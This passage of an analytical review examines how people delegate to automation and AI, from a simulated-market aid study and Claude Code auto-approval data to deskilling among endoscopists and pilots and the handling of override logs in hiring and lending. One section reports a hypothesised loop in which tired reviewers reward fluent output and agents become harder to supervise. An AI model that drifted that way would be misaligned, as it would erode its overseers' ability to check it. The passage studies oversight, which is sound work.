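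Gao and Lee compared the model with the behaviour of 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice plant in four-minute trials, with faults in either the automatic or the manual control. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variation in their use of automation. Gao and Lee chose several of the model's settings by searching for values that fitted the same data, so the close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it would otherwise be. The switching margin does seem to matter. People usually spent a whole trial in one mode, and setting the margin to zero reduced the fit in one condition from 79 percent to 6 percent.

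However, the comparison did not test Ben's trap, because every trial started in automatic mode and all the operators regularly saw the controller at work. They saw their own manual performance only if they took over, so an initial bias towards automation affected the simulated results much more than a bias against it.

In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. People who trust a controller leave it on, which gives them the chance to see it fail, but they check it less often.

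High stakes make it even harder to find out whether the person or the machine decides better. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes a model by Francis de Véricourt's team in which a person supervises a machine that makes repeated decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor focuses on getting the current case right rather than on testing the machine. A doctor who overrules a recommendation to take a biopsy has no tissue sample to show whether the recommendation was right.

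### An experiment that took the aid away

*The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on what happens when people use a prediction aid repeatedly and then lose it. The 291 participants were people in Britain recruited through an online platform. Each made five decisions in each of 12 simulated markets, choosing between a bond that always paid two units and a stock that paid either four or nothing.

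Before each decision, participants saw forecasts from four experts whose reliability followed a hidden pattern. One expert, for instance, was right 80 percent of the time when the economy was good and 50 percent when it was bad, and for another the rates were reversed. Participants knew there was a pattern and that working it out would earn them money.

For the first six markets, 149 randomly assigned participants also saw a prediction from a machine learning model. They knew how the model worked and that it had been right in about 85 percent of test cases. The researchers removed it without warning before the seventh market. The other 142 participants never saw its predictions.

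| Share of decisions that were correct | Had the aid at first | Never had the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Markets 1 to 6 | 71.7% | 60.2% |
| Markets 7 to 12, no aid for anyone | 61.9% | 65.1% |

Participants handed over more as they gained experience. *The Dependency Dilemma* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, reports that they became 1.6 percentage points less likely to overrule a prediction with each market. The chance of overruling a wrong prediction fell by 2 points, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). There is no sign that participants got better at telling which predictions to reject. In a statistical model of their choices, the prediction had nearly three times the weight of the most influential expert.

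This growing reliance was reasonable. Anyone who had followed every prediction would have been right about 85 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the participants. Overruling such an accurate aid improves accuracy only if a person can spot its mistakes, and the participants with the aid had little success at that.

The results also fit Gao and Lee's model. Participants learned the true state of the market after every decision, whether or not they had followed the prediction, so nobody could get stuck in Ben's position. They could see the aid's whole record, which was good, and they came to rely on it more.

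First impressions still had some effect. The aid's first prediction happened to be wrong for 12 percent of the participants who had it. These participants overruled 26 percent of predictions, compared with 20 percent for the others with the aid, although it was about equally accurate for both groups after that first prediction. They also did somewhat better once the aid was gone, with 65.4 percent of decisions correct against 61.4 percent. But they were only 18 of 149 people, and the difference in correct decisions is statistically weak (*p* just under 0.08).

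People who had used the aid were modestly less accurate than the others once they had to work without it, but the difference mostly faded. In the first market without the aid, former users were right 61 percent of the time and the others 66 percent. By the last market, the gap was only a point or two. The former users had missed a chance to learn a new skill rather than lost one they already had.

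Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, cite the experiment as evidence of delegation drift, their term for people turning to AI earlier and earlier until they consult it before thinking for themselves. The experiment supports only part of that. Participants did follow the prediction more often as the experiment went on, but it was already on the screen when they made each choice, so they could not choose when to consult it.

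### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

In everyday work, people choose how much to use a system, and some stop using it altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. By default, the program asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent.

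Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn in this study lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

The first trend suggests that people grow to trust the agent, though some of the extra trust may be a response to better models. The change was gradual, as one would expect if trust builds with each success. But a user's 750th session comes months after the first, often with a better model, and a newcomer who started that day might trust the agent just as much. Anthropic's own staff also intervened less, with the average number of interventions per session falling from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

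Anthropic prefers a second explanation, that experienced users supervise differently. Instead of approving every step, they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This accounts for both trends and is probably true of many users, but they may still have less control than before. A user who approves actions one by one can refuse a bad one without interrupting the agent. Suppose a new user refuses one action in a hundred, and each turn contains ten that need approval. That user blocks something in nearly 10 percent of turns, on top of the 5 percent they interrupt. An experienced user who interrupts 9 percent of turns and refuses nothing would then intervene less than the new user.

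People also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic found that 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent came when users had enough help to carry on alone. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they correct the agent or give it context in about 3 percent of turns.

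The two averages also don't show that the same people are behind both trends. One group of experienced users might auto-approve everything and rarely check what happens, while another approves each action by hand and interrupts constantly. The interruption rate in auto-approved sessions alone would be much more informative.

A third possibility is that many users wanted auto-approval all along. The program starts with manual approval, so the first sessions partly reflect Anthropic's default setting. Someone who finds the prompts annoying on the first day but doesn't change the setting until the third week looks just like someone whose trust has grown. Anthropic acknowledges that this may explain part of the shift.

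The fourth possibility is that the cautious users left. Among 1,000 new users, 200 might always auto-approve and 800 never do. If 150 of the first group and 225 of the second are still there after 750 sessions, the auto-approval rate has risen from 20 to 40 percent without anyone changing their behaviour. For departures to explain the whole increase, auto-approvers would have to be about 2.7 times as likely to stay. That seems like a large difference, but a smaller one could explain part of the increase.

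People who reached 750 sessions may differ from those who didn't. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication was an unusually committed user, averaging about five a day. In its June study of coding sessions, Anthropic found that when a session ran into trouble, apparent novices gave up with no code written 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Someone who gives up on a session may still keep using the product, but people who repeatedly have bad sessions are presumably less likely to reach 750.

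Trust probably explains some of the increase, since the prediction experiment found growing reliance in a fixed group of people with an aid that never improved. How much it explains among Claude Code users is unknown. An experiment could turn auto-approval on for a random half of new users and follow everyone, including those who leave. If people need time to build trust, many in that half would likely switch to manual approval at first and return to auto-approval later. If they just prefer fewer prompts, they would likely leave auto-approval on.

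Even if we knew whether people hand over more as they gain experience, we would not know how much real authority has moved, because that depends on whether users had been reading the requests they approved.

### Some decisions more than others

Gao and Lee's model gives each operator a single level of trust in a system, but people who delegate a varied job seem to trust the system with some parts and not others.

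*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for organising a university seminar series. An AI agent tracks which speakers have replied, proposes next steps and drafts the emails. The organiser approves or edits its proposals. Because emails to real speakers cannot be unsent, organisers can first practise on simulated ones, with a day of correspondence compressed into a minute or two.

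Ten people used the system in a laboratory over two days. They became more comfortable handing over tasks and relied on the system more. But they still wanted control in uncertain situations, particularly over unusual cases and actions that depended on context.

The system's design helps explain how both can be true. In an example from Long and colleagues, a speaker asks to present by video, and none of the organiser's rules covers this, so the agent stops and asks the organiser. The organiser allows it, and the system saves the answer as a rule so that it can handle the next such request without asking. The organiser then makes fewer decisions but has not necessarily lost authority over video talks, because if the answer had been no, the agent would have refused the later requests too.

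That holds only if the later cases are like the earlier ones. Suppose the next speaker who asks for video is due to lead a hands-on workshop. The organiser might well have refused, but the agent already has a rule, so it might not ask. People who keep only the unusual cases for themselves depend on the software to recognise which cases are unusual.

A study of ten people over two days cannot show where comfort with delegation levels off. The speakers in the laboratory study were also simulated, so a badly worded email could not offend anyone. Long and colleagues also tried the system in three real deployments, where mistakes could have social consequences.

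Anthropic's data on agents that other companies build with its models seem to count against the idea that people keep the hard cases for themselves. Humans were involved in some form in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

But a complex task in this sense may just have many steps, most of them routine, and nobody wants to approve hundreds of them. A one-step task, such as emailing a touchy professor, can still call for judgment. Within Claude Code, Anthropic also found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. So people still get to make some of the difficult decisions, though the agent largely determines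 which ones.

Software is also unusually easy to check, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the move away from step-by-step approval to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. By the logic of Gao and Lee's model, people in those fields get less information from each use, so their first impressions should matter for longer.

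### The Delegation Feedback Loop

The loop described so far changes only what people believe about a system and about themselves. In *The Cognitive Divergence*, Eliav (2026) hypothesizes that it also changes what people can do. In this "Delegation Feedback Loop", people delegate smaller and smaller tasks as AI improves, such as writing a two-sentence reply to decline a meeting. They get less practice, their abilities weaken, and they delegate still more.

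Eliav defines the delegation threshold as the level of task complexity below which a person delegates, and argues that it falls as AI improves. But under that definition, a falling threshold would mean that people delegate less. The hypothesis makes sense only if the threshold instead marks the least demanding task that a person still considers worth delegating.

Eliav sets the loop against two trends. The amount of text that a leading AI model can process at once grew from 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2017 to 2 million in 2026. Meanwhile, according to Eliav, the amount of text that a person reliably takes in while reading on a screen fell from about 16,000 tokens in 2004 to 1,800 in 2026. Eliav gets the human figures by multiplying reading time in seconds, a reading speed of 5.28 tokens per second and a factor for comprehension:

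2004: 1,515 × 5.28 × 2.0 ≈ 16,000

2026: 284 × 5.28 × 1.2 ≈ 1,800

Reading speed is the same in both years, so the whole decline comes from the other two numbers, and Eliav says that both are modelling assumptions or estimates. The underlying observations come from Gloria Mark's group at the University of California, Irvine, which measured how long office workers stay on one screen before switching. That time fell from about 150 seconds in 2004 to 47 seconds in 2016, then stayed level until the data end in 2020. Most people had no AI model to delegate their writing to in those years, so something other than this loop shortened their attention.

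Even two well-measured trends would not show that one drives the other. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to examine each link in the loop separately:

- **Better AI leads people to delegate easier tasks.** Researchers could give people assistants of different quality at random and record the easiest tasks they hand over.
- **Delegating weakens unaided ability.** This requires testing people without the assistant, as Bauer and colleagues did.
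- **Weaker ability leads people to delegate more.** Researchers could give a random half of the participants extra practice, then offer everyone the same assistant and compare how much they use it.

Most of the research has been on the second link. Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning* describes a three-month study in chess clubs. Students who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30 percent, while those who received help only when the program provided it improved by 64 percent. A study of that length could also provide evidence on the third link if it recorded whether students who fall behind start asking for help more often, and in easier positions.

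Without the third link, each improvement in AI would cause a one-off loss of practice rather than a loop. The prediction experiment did not test that link. Bauer and colleagues could have brought the aid back for a final round to see whether its former users relied on it more than people who had learned to manage without it. But former users might have followed it out of habit, so assigning practice at random would be a better test.

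If all three links hold, their strength determines whether delegation levels off. Suppose an improvement in AI leads someone to delegate ten more tasks a week, and the lost practice from every ten delegated tasks leads to three more. Those three lead to another 0.9, then another 0.27, and the total increase settles at 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14 tasks a week. If the lost practice from every ten tasks led to ten or more, the person would keep delegating until no tasks were left.

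## Does handing over decisions weaken the ability to take them back?

A bank that lets software refuse low-scoring applicants can quickly return those decisions to its loan officer, but she may no longer make them well. Bainbridge analyzed this problem in 1983 for industrial plants and aircraft, where automatic controllers ran the process and a human operator stood by in case they failed.

### The ironies of automation

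According to Bainbridge, designers who consider operators unreliable try to automate them away. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so operators are left with the rest, which is mostly watching the controller and taking over when something goes wrong. These are the hard parts of the old job, and operators no longer do the routine work that used to prepare them for these tasks.

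Experienced operators can change a plant's output smoothly by hand with few adjustments, while novices overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored the plant for years may handle the controls like a novice. If the output swings, the cause could then be a fault in the plant or the operator's last adjustment. Something is usually already wrong when a person has to take over, so the job demands more skill than usual.

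Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an alarm may not have time. Constant watching does not solve this, as Fitts and his fellow psychologists had warned in 1951. Bainbridge wrote that people can pay effective attention to a display where little happens for only about half an hour. She added that a good automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

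In 1983, many of the people supervising automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge warned that these plants depended on skills that later generations of operators would not have. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge supported her argument with a few studies but did not measure how fast skills decline or how much practice would preserve them.

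### How lost skill leads to more delegation

Bainbridge's operators lose skill because someone has automated their work. The lost skill can then become a reason to automate more, as in Eliav's Delegation Feedback Loop. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, describes this process with three quantities that change over time:

- *h*, human capability: what a person can do
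- *r*, reliance: the person's pattern of dependence on the AI
- *d*, realised delegation: how much work the person actually hands over

An organisation can influence *d* with a rule, such as a limit on automatic decisions. But capability and reliance develop through use, so a new rule does not immediately restore a lost skill.

Suppose a loan officer and a scoring program each judge 80 percent of files correctly, and all files are equally difficult. She leaves 40 percent of the files to the program, and deciding the other 60 percent keeps her in practice. For every percentage point by which the program is more accurate than she is, she hands over another 5 percent of the files. For every 10 percent of files she hands over beyond the original 40, her accuracy falls by one percentage point each quarter. Then an upgrade raises the program's accuracy to 82 percent.

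| Quarter | Program's lead at the start (points) | Files handed over | Accuracy across all files | Her own accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 50% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 55% | 80.7% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 63% | 80.3% | 75.3% |
| 4 | 6.8 | 74% | 80.2% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 10.1 | 91% | 81.1% | 66.8% |

In the sixth quarter she hands over everything. Each step looked sensible, since the program was more accurate than she was by then. But if she had kept deciding 60 percent of the files, overall accuracy would have stayed at 80.8 percent, higher than in the second, third and fourth quarters of the table.

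Once the program decides everything, accuracy is 82 percent. Keeping the officer in practice from then on would lower the bank's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, but she could take over at 80 percent accuracy instead of 67 or worse. If the program failed and she had to decide every file for one quarter, her higher accuracy would make up for about 11 quarters of that loss.

Overall accuracy has fallen, but the bank could easily misread these figures as showing that the program is becoming more useful. The officer and the program together are 1 point more accurate than she would be alone in the first quarter, and 5 points more accurate in the fourth. Heydari warns of this misreading with an example in which assisted performance falls from 90 to 85 and unaided performance from 80 to 70, so the apparent benefit of assistance grows from 10 to 15.

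People can also stop checking a system while they still have the skill to do it, like the loan officer who sensibly stopped reading files once the score had improved enough. Heydari separates this drop in effort from a loss of skill because they need different remedies. Rewarding people for checking may restore their effort, but a lost skill takes practice or retraining. Someone who stops checking for long enough may lose the skill too and need both remedies.

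### When delegation builds expertise

Heydari's model divides capability into several skills, including doing a task, overseeing it and deciding which problem to solve. Delegation can weaken one skill and strengthen another. A loan officer who hands over the clear-cut files might use the time to study borderline ones and check how those loans turned out. She could become a better judge of the cases where the program is least reliable. If the bank instead gives her more recommendations to sign, she doesn't get that practice.

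A person's ability to cover for an AI's failures depends on what they know as well as how much. In an example from Heydari, two learning histories leave people with the same unaided accuracy, 68 percent, but different abilities to cover for those failures. Someone who is right where the AI goes wrong can add much more than someone who is right mostly where the AI is also right.

People may also never learn enough to supervise an AI if they delegate nearly everything to it from the start. If they first do the work themselves and then review the AI's attempts at it, they may learn enough to delegate more of it safely later. How the AI helps also matters. Heydari cites a school experiment in which students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better while they had it, then did worse without it than students who had never used it. Students who used a tutoring version of the same model, with guidance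 based on teachers' advice, largely avoided the later loss.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

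In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the system was introduced. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

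Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The 6-point fall has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other things changed at the same time, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Detection at the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 percent, fell sharply, by 12.1 points, as one would expect if the initial rate was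 partly luck. Budzyń and colleagues raise most of these possibilities.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3 percent, also below the original 28.4, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it. But a change in the patients could also have lowered both rates.

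Even if the AI caused the fall, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have searched less hard because they had got used to the AI's help. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible. That would be a drop in effort, which should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

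A later Norwegian trial fits this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. This time the researchers measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

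| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas their own had stopped using it, so any harm may wear off after doctors stop using AI.

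The Norwegian result is only moderately reassuring. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Their results are also compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their final phase came on average about 17 months after the first, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

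*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes a three-year Japanese study of more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. This is roughly what Heydari's account of supervisory expertise would predict, but the study covered a single centre and the research team included developers of the AI system. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. If AI draws attention to trivial growths, a good detection rate could hide worse performance on dangerous ones.

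The evidence of lasting harm is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish study. We know even less about Bainbridge's later generations, the doctors who learn with AI from the beginning. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five trials and finds that AI helps these doctors while they are using it. The paper identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for further research.

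### Pilots without the flight computer

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The researchers tested hand-flying (reading the instruments and working the controls) separately from the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position and noticing when an instrument is wrong.

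The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, though only two ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells pilots how to move the controls. During arrival without either aid, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on full automation, a difference that could be due to chance. Holding the right speed was harder when they had to break off a landing and climb away.

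The pilots did much worse at the thinking. None of them still practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer, and when they had to do it, 15 of the 16 made at least one significant error. Nearly all could still tune the equipment, but they went wrong because they did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.

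Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong with a faulty altimeter, but only 11 compared it with the others in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

These results support Bainbridge's claim about knowledge more strongly than her claim about manual control. They also show that asking whether a person can still take over can mislead, because any of these pilots could have switched off the autopilot and kept the plane in the air, but most could not reliably work out where to fly it.

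Pilots whose thoughts more often drifted from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they use the time automation frees to follow the flight closely. That is plausible, but the study did not test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so the inattentive pilots may always have been worse navigators. All 16 pilots had also trained thoroughly in flying by hand, and Casner and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to pilots who learn differently.

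### Supervising AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that companies currently build and deploy agents in ways that damage human oversight, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while checking a stream of plans, actions and explanations that arrives faster than they can read it. After enough routine requests, people stop paying attention to what they are approving. They also get less practice at the work that would help them spot a bad request.

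They also describe a loop that changes the agent itself. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, their approvals may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version of the agent is then harder to supervise, though nobody intended that.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies.

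| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent asks for approval only where judgment matters, and presents related changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors and checks whether reviewers catch them |
| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the work without AI |
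| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Reviewers do not benefit personally from approving the output |

Planting errors would be the most direct way to test whether oversight works. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results against staff. Bainbridge also warned that operators may stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often. An employer would therefore have to tell reviewers which errors were planted, at least afterwards.

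Little of the case rests on direct evidence about agents. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim that people lose skills mainly on research into earlier automation, studies of chatbots, the Polish colonoscopy study and professionals' accounts of their own experience. Their most relevant evidence is a study, co-written by Passi, of experienced developers supervising coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are worrying, but they do not show that the developers used to supervise better. Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential" and give no example of an agent that became harder to supervise through it.

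*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) provides some direct evidence about attention. Participants supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, and tended to follow the agent's path and neglect the rest of the page. Two inspected only the browser tab that the agent had opened and missed manipulated options in other tabs. Still, in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. Narrowed attention during supervision also doesn't by itself show a lasting loss of skill.

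In Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than newcomers, but nobody measured whether they caught more of the important errors. The figures therefore don't settle whether oversight declines either. Researchers could test this by giving developers planted errors to find every few months and having a random half of the developers work without an agent one day a week.

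Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect adapting to agents to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to do so.

### Skills that people no longer need

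Some lost skills may not be worth keeping. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to something else, as they did with calculators and autopilots. A doctor who spends less time scanning for polyps could spend more on inspecting blind spots and choosing treatment. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

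The objection is partly right. In the loan example, a bank that would never need its officer to take over does best by letting her skill fade, because the program alone is right more often. Bainbridge accepted something similar for industrial plants, where a process that is simple and cheap to shut down can be shut down automatically, so nobody has to stabilise it by hand. A bank can also stop lending for a few days while it repairs its program, but a plane in flight can't stop while its automation is repaired.

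Losing a skill matters more when people use that skill to judge the machine. Pilots might never need to tune a radio beacon again, but they still need to notice when they are in the wrong place. People who have forgotten long division can use a calculator safely if they can still tell that an answer is ten times too large. Heydari argues that a skill is more worth preserving when it is hard to relearn, hard to replace or especially useful after a failure or a change in conditions.

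van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. This is close to Bainbridge's period of manual control in every shift. Simulators can help, but nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems.

An organisation also needs to keep some people practised in a skill to find out whether that skill has become obsolete. If the bank compares the program only with an officer who is out of practice, it cannot tell how a practised officer would do. The bank may still have a rule for withdrawing the program's authority in an emergency, but the rule will not help much if nobody can do the work.

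## What do organisations do with records of human overrides?

The loan officer in the opening example lost the authority to decide on low-scoring applicants because the bank had logged her overrides and compared the results with the program's recommendations. Managers can use such a log to widen discretion as well as narrow it, and many firms could keep one. At Zalando, a large European online retailer, for example, algorithms price the vast majority of products, but managers monitor the prices and can override them, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues.

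The most careful studies of hiring and stock decisions find that staff override too often on average. They also suggest that banning overrides would lose some of what staff know, and that an ordinary log is a poor guide to which overrides to allow.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated 48 percent of applicants green (high potential), 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. The firms encouraged their hiring managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

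The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. The median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training, so turnover was expensive. After a location introduced the test, its new workers stayed about 25 percent longer.

The researchers then counted exceptions, pairs in which a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one in the same pool, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. They divided the number of exceptions in each pool by the largest number possible to get an exception rate. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager has hired one yellow over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have made six, the maximum, so the exception rate is a third. The average rate across nearly 3,700 pools was 22 percent.

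Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job tenures about 6 percent shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that a firm staffed by managers at the 10th percentile of exception rates would keep its workers about 15 percent longer than one staffed by managers at the 90th.

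The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only because every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. But the pattern held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. The managers might also have been choosing people who worked faster but left sooner. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and found no sign that exceptions raised it.

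Their most direct check used applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Among those passed over for a red applicant, greens stayed roughly 14 percent longer than the red applicant and yellows roughly 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 percent longer, but that estimate is imprecise. The applicants hired later may have been better than those who were never hired, so the comparison could be somewhat unfair to the managers.

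The study gives good evidence that many exceptions were mistakes or favouritism, but weaker evidence for letting the test decide alone, which none of the firms tried. A manager might make five good exceptions because of something she learned in interviews, then fifteen more on a hunch. Her record would look worse than a colleague's who stopped at five, but a firm that banned exceptions would lose both managers' good ones. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting discretion mainly for managers who make many exceptions, or giving managers more feedback on how their hires turn out. They also warn that limits could demoralise managers, and that a manager's judgment may be worth more in skilled or complex jobs.

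### Outcomes that nobody sees

Hiring records have the same gap as lending records, since nobody knows how long an applicant would have stayed in a job that went to someone else. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. Because of it, an organisation can draw the wrong conclusion from a log of overrides even when every entry is accurate.

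Suppose a program judging 1,000 loan applications alone would get 900 right. A loan officer overrides it 50 times. She grants 30 loans that the program would have refused, and 8 of these borrowers repay while 22 default. She refuses 20 loans that the program would have granted, and 12 of these applicants would have defaulted while 8 would have repaid. In total, 20 of her overrides help and 30 do harm.

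The bank sees results only for the 30 loans she granted. She was right on 27 percent of those, so the managers may well conclude that she should stop overriding. She was right on 60 percent of the loans she refused, and on 40 percent of all 50.

The table compares the bank's options. As in the opening example, a good loan earns one unit and a default loses eight.

| Policy | Overrides that help | Overrides that harm | Correct decisions | Profit compared with the program alone |
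|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish overrides | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Keep them all | 20 | 30 | 890 | −80 |
| Allow her only to refuse loans | 12 | 8 | 904 | +88 |
| Allow only the overrides that help | 20 | 0 | 920 | +104 |

Abolishing overrides is better than keeping them all, but allowing only overrides that refuse a loan is better still. No bank could apply the policy in the last row, because nobody knows in advance which overrides will help. Any bank could adopt the refusals-only rule in the third row, but its ordinary records contain no evidence for the rule, because they don't show how refused loans would have turned out.

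The bank could find out by making a random quarter of the loans she refuses. That would be about five loans a month, of which three would default, at a cost of 22 units. It would also be slow, because 50 overrides are too few to judge an officer by, even when every outcome is visible. An officer who is right half the time will score 20 or fewer out of 50 about one month in ten, so in most months a bank with ten such officers will have at least one who seems to deserve a ban.

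Staff may also have information that the program lacks. One officer refuses a loan because she has heard that the applicant's biggest customer is about to close, and another because he dislikes the applicant's line of work. The log records both refusals in the same way. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithm-assisted college advising, recommends collecting data on the algorithm's outputs and on how staff interpret and act on its recommendations. It also suggests randomly assigning advisers to students, which would help separate the effect of the adviser's judgment from that of the tool.

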